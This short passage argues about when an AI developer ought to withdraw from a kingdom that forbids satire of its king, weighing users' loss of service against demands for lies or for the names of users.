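Leaving the kingdom over the limerick alone would be a mistake. If one request in 10,000 concerns the king, the developer would stop helping with the other 9,999 to avoid an omission it could have disclosed. Leaving makes sense if the kingdom demands lies or the names of people who ask for satire. Local users would still be worse off, and a state-approved chatbot might replace the model and repeat the official story. The developer could reduce that harm by keeping products the demand doesn't affect, such as a coding tool, provided it doesn't have to hand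 over their users' names.
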